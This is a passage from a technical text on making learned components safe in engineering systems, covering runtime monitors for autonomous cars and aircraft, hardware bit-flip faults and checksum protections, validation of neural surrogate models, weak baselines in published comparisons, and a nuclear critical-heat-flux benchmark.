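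In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of caution in a simulated car. The monitor finds obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and a geometric method that needs no training. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 m, for example, the guarantee at 20 m covers obstacles at least 0.7 m tall.

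The team made the network ignore a parked obstacle and ran each test ten times:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided every time | Completed 10 of 10 routes |
| Network with monitor | Never collided | Completed 1 of 10 |
| Monitor also uses the network's lane markings | Never collided | Completed 7 of 10 |

The original monitor braked for obstacles that were not in the way. The improved one uses the network's lane markings to decide which obstacles matter. Bansal and colleagues prove that this preserves the original guarantee if the lane markings are right, the sensors work and the obstacles are stationary. They call lane detection independent of obstacle detection because neither uses the other's output, but in their test one network produces both from the same sensor data. Glare could therefore make the network miss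 an obstacle and a lane marking together, and the monitor might then detect the obstacle but place it in the wrong lane. They find that the improved design can be riskier than the original when lane and obstacle detection both fail.

### How much a monitor reduces the risk

Harm requires the model to err and the monitor to miss the error:

P(harm) = P(model error) × P(monitor misses it, given a model error)

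If the model errs once in a thousand encounters and the monitor misses 1% of errors, whatever their cause, the probability of harm per encounter is 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵. But the 1% has to apply to the errors the model makes in operation. Suppose engineers measured it by inserting random errors into recordings from clear days, while half the real errors occur when low sun dazzles the camera. If the monitor uses the same camera and misses 99% of those, it misses 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1% = 50% overall. The probability of harm is then 5 × 10⁻⁴, so the monitor halves the risk instead of cutting it a hundredfold.

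The fallback can fail too. If it fails once in every 200 times it is needed, the favourable figure rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of the model's errors, engineers need to see it catch 299 errors without a miss. At one error per thousand encounters, that takes about 299,000 encounters, as many as it takes to show that the whole system's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per encounter. They can collect errors faster with a deliberately bad network, but then they have to show that its errors resemble those of the real one. Confidence in the monitor therefore has to come mainly from its design, especially its use of a separate sensor and a method that doesn't depend on the same training data.

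The miss rate also depends on both the model and the monitor. Nagarajan and colleagues say one benefit of runtime assurance is that manufacturers can upgrade the learned component with little recertification. This is safe if the monitor catches every dangerous state, whatever causes it. But if the safety case relies on a measured miss rate, the team has to measure it again after each upgrade, because the new network may make errors that the monitor is more likely to miss.

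### Why similar models fail together

A second neural network seems an obvious monitor for the first. Reliability engineers estimate the benefit of such a pair with the beta factor, β, the share of one component's failures that also affect the other. If each fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If two networks each fail with probability p = 10⁻³, the probability that both fail together is 10⁻⁶ when their failures are independent, but about 10⁻⁴ when they share 10% of their failures. A third network of the same kind would barely help, because the shared failures would affect it too.

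Networks trained on similar data share failures because their data contain the same gaps, labelling mistakes and misleading backgrounds. All five FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms made the same mistake about Hurricane Lee, so a majority vote among them would not have corrected it. If two of three networks fail because of a shared gap, a majority vote rejects the third network's correct answer.

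Different random starting weights do little to stop redundant models from making the same errors, and different network designs still learn from the same examples. A different type of sensor helps more. For example, a radio receiver detects a transmitting aircraft just as easily whether the aircraft is white over snow or dark over grass.

### The runway taxiing demonstration

Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace built a runtime-assurance system around a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline from camera images. The project's page on Assured Autonomy says that the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods:

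| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up measured velocity | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by its edges and pattern | GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured acceleration | Both others are unavailable |

The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t², which is 0.5 m after 10 seconds but 18 m after a minute.

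A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence. Another program predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, gives the network time to improve its estimate and avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the training data, which helps determine when normal taxiing can resume. The team generated the selector and the command program from formal specifications, with a proof that both programs satisfy those specifications.

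To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace presents these as individual runs and gives no miss rate or false-stop rate. The runs show that the mechanism can handle a realistic distribution shift, but the 1% in the calculation above cannot be estimated from them. The monitors are also less independent of the network when GPS fails, because low sun or a wet runway could cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor.

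In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to find conditions in which an experimental Boeing network failed, then retrained the network on what they found. This eliminated several failures. After such retraining, the monitors intervene less often, but they still protect against failures that the search didn't find.

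Cofer's team later flight-tested a collision-avoidance network against a second aircraft (Cofer, 2023, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*). The network and a conventional planner each propose a route. The assurance software predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether they stay far enough apart and selects a plan. The trials included an intentionally defective network and a moving storm.

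### Flight trials in 2026

The US Air Force tests autonomous flight on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports X-62 flights in which software enforced limits on altitude, position and the load on the aircraft. As the aircraft approached a limit, the software gradually took control from the pilot, even when the pilot deliberately flew unsafely. It could hold the aircraft at a limit for long periods, with minor violations. Deliberately unsafe flying is a demanding test of the software, but a neural network may make different errors from a human pilot.

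In April 2026, AI agents steered the same aircraft toward an airborne target using live infrared data, as Kohler reports for the Air Force. DefenseScoop (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if none involved a safety failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 10% per intercept. A separate programme that month tested rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

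### How one bit can ruin a network

Cosmic rays, ageing and manufacturing defects can corrupt a bit in a computer's memory or cause an arithmetic error. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* that such faults become more common as transistors get smaller.

A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight bits for an exponent E and 23 for a fraction:

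value = ±(1 + fraction) × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷

In 32-bit floating point, a weight of 0.5, or 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the first exponent bit flips, the stored exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A flip in the last fraction bit would change the weight by only 0.00000006. The first exponent bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all weights in a typical network, so flipping that bit could greatly enlarge almost any of them.

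In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped bits in the weights of 19 image classifiers. Most had at least one weight in which a single flip reduced accuracy by over 90%. The team estimated that 40–50% of all weights contain a bit whose flip would reduce accuracy by more than 10%. An attacker would choose those bits, but a random fault usually hits a harmless one. If each vulnerable weight has one such bit out of 32, about 1.4% of random flips reduce accuracy by more than 10%.

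The effect of a fault also depends on whether it corrupts a weight, which affects every image until the computer reloads the network, or an intermediate result, which affects only one of the roughly nine images in which the aircraft detector could find an intruder. Networks with 8-bit integer weights are less vulnerable to weight faults, because if the weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, flipping one bit changes a weight by at most about 0.5.

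Huge values can also disable a badly written monitor. They can overflow to infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives the value "not a number". Any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than another is false, so the rule "brake if the error exceeds 4 m" never triggers. Writing the rule as "continue only if the error is at most 4 m" is safer because a false result then stops the aircraft.

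### Silent data corruption in AI processors

Silent data corruption occurs when a processor returns a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors, and attributes six to silent corruption. That is roughly 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per processor-hour. Ranjbar and colleagues give 10⁻⁸ failures per hour as the limit for the strictest automotive safety level, which is about 28 times lower than this rate.

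The comparison is rough. Many corruptions do no harm, so Meta's count may overstate the danger, but it also misses any corruption that nobody noticed. Conditions in a data centre also differ from those in an aircraft, where cosmic rays are more intense. Still, the gap is large enough that a designer cannot assume an unprotected processor meets the strictest limit.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines defective machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. Most errors were small, but models trained on these machines could end up with different weights from models trained on healthy ones, and the loss sometimes jumped. Corruption during training is easier to manage than corruption in flight because engineers test the finished weights.

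### Range checks and selective duplication

A range check records the largest value that each layer produces on normal data and limits later values to that maximum. If a layer never exceeded 40 in training, a corrupted value of 10³⁸ becomes 40, and the rest of the network can often still produce the correct output. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2021) injected faults into eight networks and found that range limits made them 3 to 50 times more resilient, with no loss of accuracy and negligible extra computation.

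Range checks miss errors that stay within the normal range. For example, if the second exponent bit of a 0.5 weight flips, its stored exponent falls from 126 to 62 and the weight becomes practically zero, which is still within that range. The limits can also distort a correct but unusually large value when the input is unfamiliar.

Selective duplication runs the most vulnerable calculations twice and compares the results. If layers that take 20% of the computing time cause 80% of the harmful errors, repeating them catches up to 80% of all harmful errors for 20% more computing time. The second run should use a different processor core, because a defective core can produce the same error twice. Both runs can also produce the same wrong result if they read the same corrupted weight, so the stored weights need a separate check.

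A hardware fault that makes one of the bracket surrogate's 100,000 predicted stresses too low could cause the search to select that bracket. Repeating just that prediction would expose a transient fault, and running the full simulation on the selected bracket would expose either a transient or a permanent one.

### The checksum test for matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their computing time on matrix multiplication. Huang and Abraham (1984) showed how to check it cheaply in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*. Take this product, with rows separated by semicolons:

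[1 2; 3 4] × [5 6; 7 8] = [19 22; 43 50]

The columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying this row of sums by the second matrix gives the column sums that the answer should have:

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

They match 19 + 43 and 22 + 50. Similarly, the rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives the expected row sums of the product, 41 and 93.

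Now suppose a bit flip turns 43 into 59. The first column adds up to 78 instead of 62, and the second row to 109 instead of 93. Both are 16 too high, so the error is where that column and row cross, and subtracting 16 corrects it.

Multiplying two n by n matrices the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and the two checks add 2n². That is an increase of 2/n, or 0.2% for n = 1,000, although additions and memory access raise the actual overhead. If the second matrix contains the weights, engineers can store its row sums before the flight. If a weight changes later, the answer will not match the stored sums. Sums calculated from the damaged weights would match the wrong answer, and the check would miss the error.

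Floating-point rounding makes the sums differ slightly even without a fault, so the test needs a tolerance and misses errors below it. The test also doesn't cover steps between the multiplications, such as ReLU.

### Choosing a combination

| Protection | What it can catch | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor and fallback | Errors from any cause that bring the system near a measurable limit | Monitoring interval plus the fallback's response | Extra sensors, high-assurance software, false alarms |
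| Range check | Values far outside the normal range | Almost none | Very little computation |
| Selective duplication | Passing faults in the repeated calculations | Until the second run finishes | In proportion to the work repeated |
| Matrix checksum | Multiplication errors above the tolerance, and changed weights if the sums are stored | Until the multiplication finishes | Small for large matrices |

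Ranjbar and colleagues argue that protecting a system only in hardware takes too much power, space and time for most embedded systems, and recommend spreading protection across hardware, software and application. For the aircraft detector, that could mean error-correcting memory, stored checksums for the weights, range checks on each layer and a radio receiver as an independent source of traffic data.

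None of these protections would catch the error if the detector missed a white glider flying without a transmitter in front of a snowfield. The weights would be intact, every value would lie in its normal range, repeated calculations would agree and the checksums would match. The receiver would pick up no signal, so the system would not warn the pilot.

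## Verifying and validating a model that replaces a simulation

Runtime monitors and fallbacks offer little protection when engineers use a surrogate in design, so the engineers have to find its errors before anyone acts on its results. The numbers below are invented, except those from named studies.

### Sixteen recommendations in four parts

Computational scientists have checked simulations systematically for decades. Jakeman and colleagues adapt their practices to learned models in 16 recommendations:

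| Part | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | State (1) the purpose and prior knowledge, (2) the domains of use, (3) the quantities of interest and (4) the model's structure |
| Verification | Check (5) the code on simple test problems and (6) the accuracy on realistic ones |
| Validation | (7) Calibrate with probabilities, (8) validate for the purpose and (9) quantify the uncertainty of predictions |
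| Continuous credibility building | Document (10) the data, (11) their processing, (12) sensitivity to training choices and (13) the choice of hyperparameters; (14) test the software and make results reproducible; (15) compare with alternatives; (16) explain predictions |

A quantity of interest is the output on which a decision depends. Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers. Jakeman and colleagues offer the list as a starting point for discussion. They consider validation relevant mainly to studies that make a claim about a real system, but they think the other parts also apply to papers that only introduce an algorithm.

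A surrogate's purpose determines where it has to be accurate. A design search needs accurate stresses along its path, whereas a risk assessment needs them across all the conditions that might occur.

### From a trained network to a glacier forecast

Jakeman and colleagues illustrate the framework with a forecast of how much ice Greenland's Humboldt Glacier will lose by 2100, loosely based on a 2023 study by He and colleagues. Conventional programs calculate the ice's velocity from the shallow-shelf approximation, a simplified form of the full flow equations. The learned version replaces this step with a DeepONet, a type of neural operator. A neural operator is a network whose inputs and outputs are whole fields, such as the ice thickness at every point. The DeepONet takes the thickness and the friction between ice and ground, and returns the velocity. The conventional solver supplies the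 training data.

The model has to work in four domains:

| Domain | Conditions | Prediction to check |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Simple artificial ice sheets | The entire state of the ice |
| Calibration | The glacier in a steady state | Surface velocity |
| Validation | The last decade | Movement of the grounding line, where the ice begins to float |
| Application | The period to 2100 | Loss of ice |

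The physics becomes more complex and the data scarcer from top to bottom. No measurements exist for 2100, but the team can run the conventional solver for thinner ice and other future conditions and add the results to the training data. A network trained only on present-day conditions could fail in the same way as the cyclone networks trained without strong storms.

Calibration here means fitting the model's physical inputs to measurements, not correcting its probabilities. The friction under the glacier is unknown, so the team keeps the trained network's weights fixed and searches for the friction values that best reproduce the measured surface velocities. Jakeman and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for this step because these methods give a range of plausible friction values instead of a single best fit.

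Calibration can hide a network's errors. If the network predicts velocities that are 5% too low, the search compensates with too little friction, and the model matches today's velocities. The match may disappear when the ice thins, because the two errors need not change together. Validation therefore needs a different measurement, not used in training or calibration, such as the movement of the grounding line. Passing this test shows only that the model can reproduce the past decade.

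### Code verification with a known answer

Code verification requires a problem with a known answer. In the method of manufactured solutions, the engineer chooses the answer first and then works out which problem it solves. Take the equation

−u″(x) = f(x), with u = 0 at x = 0 and x = 1,

and choose u = sin(πx). Differentiating twice gives f = π² sin(πx). The engineer enters this f into the program and compares the output with sin(πx). A standard second-order method approximates u″ from three neighbouring grid points:

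u″(x) ≈ [u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)] / h²

Its error at x = 0.5 depends on the grid spacing h:

| Grid spacing h | Error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00827 |
| 0.05 | 0.00206 |
| 0.025 | 0.00051 |

Halving the grid spacing cuts the error to a quarter, as theory predicts. If a programming mistake put the right-hand boundary one grid cell too far out, the error would only about halve each time. The output might still look plausible on a fine grid, but the error's slower decrease would reveal the bug.

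The same trick produces test data for a neural operator. For u = a sin(πx) + b sin(2πx), the matching input is f = aπ² sin(πx) + 4bπ² sin(2πx). Each random choice of a and b gives an exact example with almost no computation. The engineer trains the network to predict u from f, then tests it on new values of a and b.

The network has no guaranteed rate of improvement. Theory gives rates for some learned models, including Gaussian processes, but not for most neural networks. No general rule relates a network's width and depth to the amount of data. Training can also stop at a poor solution, so the error often levels off.

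### What to report for a network

Jakeman and colleagues recommend measuring how the error changes with the training data and with the randomness of training. The results might look like this:

| Training examples | Average error | Best and worst of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0% | 3.1–5.2% |
| 400 | 2.0% | 1.5–2.7% |
| 1,600 | 1.2% | 0.7–2.1% |
| 6,400 | 1.1% | 0.6–2.0% |

At first, quadrupling the data halves the error, the usual rate when random sampling is the main limit. Beyond 1,600 examples, more data barely helps, and the worst run has about three times the error of the best. If a paper reported only the best run's error of 0.6%, readers would not see that the improvement levels off or that the runs differ this much.

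To find the cause of an error, engineers can measure optimisation error by repeating the training on the same data with different random seeds, and sampling error by keeping the seed and changing the data. Jakeman and colleagues also suggest generating test data from a network with random weights. A second network of the same design could reproduce those data exactly, so any remaining error must come from training or from too few examples.

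Many studies leave out even basic details. A review of more than 140 highly cited papers on machine learning in environmental research, which Jakeman and colleagues cite, found that 19.6% used a formal method to choose hyperparameters and another 25.7% used trial and error.

### Solution verification

Realistic problems have no known exact answer, but engineers can estimate a conventional solver's error by running it on two grids. Suppose the bracket simulation gives a peak stress of 330 megapascals on its normal grid and 318 on a grid twice as coarse. If the method is second-order, the coarse grid's error is four times the normal grid's, so the difference of 12 megapascals is three times the normal grid's error. The normal grid's error is therefore 4 megapascals, and the exact solution is about 334. This calculation is called Richardson extrapolation.

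Estimating error from a known rate of convergence doesn't work for a neural network, because doubling the width or the amount of data doesn't necessarily reduce the error by a known factor. Engineers instead repeat the tests from code verification on realistic benchmarks. For the glacier, these benchmarks are the standard MISMIP test cases. If a full study of data and model sizes would take too much computing, Jakeman and colleagues prioritize the configuration that the team will deploy.

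### Combining the errors

A forecast inherits the errors of a conventional simulation and adds two from learning:

| Source of error | In the glacier forecast | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The solver's grid and time steps | Refine the grid |
| Inputs | Future ocean temperature and snowfall | Run many plausible futures |
| Parameters | Friction under the ice | Bayesian calibration |
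| Model structure | Simplified equations and missing processes | Compare with independent measurements |
| Sampling | A limited number of training simulations | Retrain on different sets |
| Optimisation | Training ends at different solutions | Retrain with different seeds |

Suppose these errors have standard deviations, as percentages of the predicted ice loss, of 1% for numerical error, 8% for inputs, 6% for parameters, and 2% each for sampling and optimisation. If they are independent, the total is

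√(1² + 8² + 6² + 2² + 2²) = 10.4%.

Measuring only the spread between the networks in an ensemble would miss most of this. Perfect training would reduce the total only to 10.0%, so better measurements of the glacier would help more than additional training simulations.

The total leaves out model structure, whose effect is hard to quantify because experiments rarely cover all conditions of use. The formula also fails for errors that are always in the same direction, such as the bias in the search for the lightest bracket.

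### Why a good test score is not validation

Suppose strain gauges on the winning bracket indicate 350 megapascals, because the real corner is sharper than the one in the drawing. The surrogate's prediction of 290 is then 60 megapascals too low, but comparing it with the simulation's 330 can reveal only 40 megapascals of that error.

A surrogate can even score better on the test by reproducing the solver's errors. A simple first-order method for moving a wave across a grid flattens the wave. If the wave is eight cells long and moves half a cell per step, its height falls to 21% after 20 steps, although the exact solution keeps its height constant. A surrogate that copied this flattening would get a perfect score on held-out runs from the same solver.

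*The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) measured how trained networks change waves of different lengths and found patterns that matched the solvers used to generate the training data. The patterns appeared in two kinds of network on a simple transport equation, and also on a nonlinear one. Test data from a more accurate solver would expose these inherited errors. A surrogate with a low average error can also violate conservation or become unstable, as a later section discusses.

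### Weak baselines

Speed is the usual reason for replacing a simulation, so the evidence for a replacement model includes a comparison with the conventional solver. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed studies that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Of 76 articles that claimed to outperform a conventional method, 60 (79%) compared it with a weak baseline.

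McGreivy and Hakim apply two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional solver also runs much faster on a coarser grid, where it is less accurate, so a rough surrogate's speedup over a very accurate solver may come only from the difference in accuracy. The second is to compare with an efficient method for the problem.

They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, including these:

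| Learned method | Published result | Result with stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| DeepONet, one-dimensional transport | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Learned flow solver by Kochkov and colleagues | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Poisson equation solver by Tang and colleagues | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

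The conventional method did better in seven of the ten cases. The DeepONet result is for a very simple equation and doesn't show that the glacier network is slow.

Negative results seldom appear in this literature. Of 232 sampled abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 reported only positive ones and none reported only negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than conventional solvers for these problems. Only 8% of those papers' abstracts compared the networks' speed or computing requirements with a conventional solver's, against 80% for the articles that claimed an advantage.

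The review is strong evidence about the field it covers, particularly because the repeated experiments confirm the problem. However, its search ended in April 2023 and excluded solid mechanics and surrogates that predict only a summary quantity. The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence about a surrogate for a bracket's peak stress.

### Comparisons with stronger solvers

Later work has largely accepted the criticism. *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) attributes weak baselines partly to researchers from outside fluid dynamics who may not know the most efficient solvers. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) distinguishes whether a surrogate can predict the outcome from whether it does so with less computation than an optimised solver. In chaotic flows, small errors grow until no forecast is useful, so a surrogate's speed has no value beyond that point.

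Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared neural operators with conventional solvers suited to each of three problems:

- For water seeping through rock, the network was faster mainly because its calculations suit modern processors.
- For a flow that changes over time, it replaced many small time steps with fewer large ones.
- For air pressure on a car, it predicted the pressure on the surface directly, without calculating the flow around the car.

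In all three cases, the neural operator was much faster at low to moderate accuracy, and the conventional solver was better when the task required high accuracy. Adding data or enlarging the network brought diminishing improvements. Huang and Stuart left out the computation needed for training, which favours the network, so the conventional solver's advantage at high accuracy is especially convincing. The network's speed advantage in the car case is less certain, because the baseline, OpenFOAM, is a general industrial program and a specialised solver might be faster.

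### The break-even point

Training costs matter when a team will use the surrogate only a limited number of times. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, develop a measure that McGreivy and Hakim had suggested:

break-even number of uses = B / (C_solver − C_surrogate)

B is the computing time needed to generate the training data and train the surrogate. The other two terms are the computing times for one run of an equally accurate solver and one run of the surrogate.

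Suppose a team runs 1,000 training simulations of 10 hours each and spends another 500 hours training the surrogate. B is then 10,500 hours. If a surrogate run takes almost no time, the surrogate breaks even with the 10-hour solver after 1,050 uses. But if a coarser solver matches the surrogate's accuracy in one hour, the break-even point rises to 10,500 uses. If the coarser solver is at least as fast as the surrogate, the surrogate never breaks even.

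Zhang and colleagues tested eight models and found that, for some simple flow problems, a model had to be used hundreds of thousands of times to be worthwhile. Harder problems, such as those with more dimensions or more turbulent flow, required fewer uses. Tests on simple problems may therefore understate the value of surrogates for computationally demanding simulations.

The formula compares single runs, but a team should compare the computing time for the whole task. The bracket surrogate needed 500 six-hour simulations, or 3,000 hours, far less than the 600,000 hours needed to simulate all 100,000 candidates. But if a conventional search that improves one design step by step could find the lightest bracket in 50 simulations, it would take only 300 hours. The surrogate would be worthwhile only if the team reused it for at least ten such searches.

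### The critical heat flux benchmark

In a nuclear reactor, boiling water carries heat away from the fuel rods efficiently up to a limit called the critical heat flux. Above that limit, cooling suddenly gets worse, and a rod can overheat and fail. If a model predicts a limit of 1,500 kilowatts per square metre and the prediction is 50% too high, a rod giving off 1,000 has no margin, even though the predicted margin is 500.

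The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) runs an international benchmark for models that predict this limit. *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei et al., 2024) specifies the first phase. Participants train their models on 24,579 measurements from 59 sources, collected over 60 years in evenly heated vertical tubes. These measurements come from experiments, so testing a model against them compares it with reality, unlike testing the bracket surrogate against its simulation.

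The baseline is a lookup table from 2006, which has an average error of 19.8% on the full database. (The specification lists this figure as the root-mean-square error and 36.3% as the average error. The labels must have been swapped, because a root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average absolute error.) An example network reduced the average error to 8.0%, but it was trained on 80% of the measurements.

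The organisers also prepared a blind test of 560 measurements, for which they withheld the critical heat flux. They withheld the inlet temperature too, because it would have given the answer away. All the heat that the water gains comes through the tube wall, so

heat flux = G × D × Δh / (4L)

where G is the mass flow per unit area, D the tube's diameter, L its heated length and Δh the energy gained by each kilogram of water. With 1,000 kg/m²s, 8 mm, 2 m and 1,000 kJ/kg, the heat flux is 1,000 kW/m². A model that received the conditions at both ends of the tube could learn this sum and score almost perfectly without predicting anything, a form of leakage.

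### Results of the blind test

Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, reported preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions:

| Data | Measurements | Error of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Public database, including training data | 24,579 | 3–5 times lower than the table's |
| Blind test within the training range | About 310 | 2–3 times lower |
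| Blind test, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | Up to 2 times lower |
| Blind test, mass flow above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | No comparison, because the table ends there |

The advantage shrinks farther from the training data. Models based on decision trees seemed to extrapolate better than neural networks, but this is weak evidence that they are safe outside the training range. A decision tree sorts inputs by yes-or-no questions, so it gives the same prediction for any tube wider than those in its data as it does for the widest one. The lookup table assumes that critical heat flux is inversely proportional to the square root of the diameter. If that trend continued to 37.5 mm, the widest tube in the blind test, a prediction that stayed at its 16 mm value would be dangerous because it would overestimate the critical heat flux by 53%.

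Another test varies one input and holds the rest constant. In one of these "slices", the example network predicts 305 kW/m² for a 5 mm tube, 450 for 8 mm, 377 for 11 mm and 484 for 15 mm. The lookup table's predictions fall smoothly over the same range. The network's average error of 8.0% does not reveal these swings. Most of the submitted models showed no obvious overfitting in the slices, but they disagreed widely where measurements were missing, even inside the overall range of the data.

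The second phase moves towards real reactor fuel, starting with ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes and later covering bundles of fuel rods. Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025) compiled published measurements for the channels and tubes in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, the final report on the first phase is due at the end of 2026, and the next deadline for submissions is scheduled for September 2027.

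### From tubes to fuel bundles

Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, tested models trained on tube data on rod bundles. They built the models into CTF, a program that simulates water and steam in the channels between fuel rods, and compared the predictions with 4,863 experiments. Some models predict the critical heat flux directly, while hybrid models learn a correction to the lookup table. They tested both types with and without the heated length as an input.

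| Model | Average error, tubes | Average error, bundles | Median error, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 20.0% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| Network without length | 13.8% | 25.9% | 20.2% |
| Hybrid without length | 12.7% | 22.6% | 15.5% |
| Network with length | 8.8% | 21.8% | 18.3% |
| Hybrid with length | 8.3% | 27.3% | 21.8% |

The model that scored best on tubes was barely better than the lookup table on bundles. The hybrid without heated length had a much worse tube score but the lowest median error on bundles, so an engineer choosing between the two hybrids by test score would have picked the wrong one. The benchmark's specification had warned that heated length correlates with critical heat flux in the database without necessarily causing it, yet nearly all participants used it. The bundle results don't settle whether that was a mistake, because heated length made the hybrid worse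 but the direct network better.

Checking each input's range separately would have missed much of the shift from tubes to bundles. About 67% of the bundle conditions lay within the tube data's range for every input, but only 49% lay within the tube data's convex hull, or 36% with heated length included. The diameter also changes meaning, from the width of the pipe in a tube to an equivalent value for the irregular gap between rods in a bundle.

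The errors in the table include those of CTF, which supplies the local flow conditions. In one example, varying the coefficient for turbulent mixing between channels changed the calculated safety margin by more than 45%. An earlier recommended value for this coefficient came from minimising the error of one critical heat flux formula, so it may have compensated for that formula's faults, as friction can in the glacier model. Furlong and colleagues avoided this by using a mixing formula from separate experiments.

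Even the hybrid with the lowest median error was wrong by more than 25% in 29% of the bundle experiments, compared with 46% for the lookup table. All the models tended to predict too low a limit, which is the safe direction, but a typical error doesn't show how often a model predicts a limit that is dangerously high. The comparison also leaves out 72 experiments for which CTF produced no reliable solution. About 85% of these had low water flow, as occurs in a reactor core when its pumps fail.

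## Preserving physical laws and numerical accuracy when a component is learned

A hybrid model is a conventional program with learned parts, such as CTF with Furlong and colleagues' heat-flux models. How far a network's error can reach the answer depends on the job the network does:

| Learned part | What it supplies | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | A first estimate for an iterative solver | Usually more iterations |
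| Preconditioner | A transformation that makes the equations easier to solve | Slow convergence, or none |
| Closure | The effect of processes too small for the grid | Enters the answer at every step |
| Time-stepper | The entire next state | Enters the answer and becomes the next input |

The numbers below are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Starting guesses and preconditioners

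A simulation of the bracket comes down to a large set of linear equations, Ax = b. Here b contains the loads, x the unknown displacements and A the stiffnesses that connect them. An iterative solver starts from a guess for x and improves it step by step. After each step it calculates the residual,

r = b − Ax,

and it stops when r is small enough compared with b. The residual depends only on the equations and the current x, so a solver can apply the same test to a neural network's guess as to a guess of all zeros.

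A good initial guess saves a fixed number of iterations, as *FEVessel* (2026) shows for pressure vessels. Suppose each iteration cuts the residual by 10%, and the network's guess has a residual 100 times smaller than a guess of zero. The network's guess then saves about 44 iterations, which is two-thirds of the 66 the solver would otherwise need for a tolerance of 10⁻³, but only a quarter of the 175 it would need for 10⁻⁸.

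*NOWS* (Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues, 2025) reports that starting a solver from a learned guess cut computing time by up to 90%. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (Meng, Zhao and Heinlein, 2026) describes this use as low-risk because the solver stays unchanged, but notes that no general theory guarantees an improvement over classical guesses, such as the solution from the previous time step.

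A preconditioner changes how fast the solver converges. It multiplies both sides of the equations by a matrix M⁻¹ that roughly undoes A. The benefit depends on the condition number κ, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. For the conjugate gradient method, the standard solver for equations like the bracket's,

error after k iterations ≤ 2 [(√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)]ᵏ × initial error.

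The solver needs at most 726 iterations to cut the error by a factor of a million if the condition number κ is 10,000, and at most 73 if a preconditioner reduces κ to 100.

A learned preconditioner has to meet the solver's conditions. Meng and colleagues note that the conjugate gradient method requires a fixed, linear, symmetric and positive definite preconditioner. Most neural networks are nonlinear, so they need a "flexible" version of the solver. The solver's final convergence test also has to use the unpreconditioned residual, b − Ax. Some programs test the preconditioned residual instead, and a faulty preconditioner that shrinks part of it could make them stop too early.

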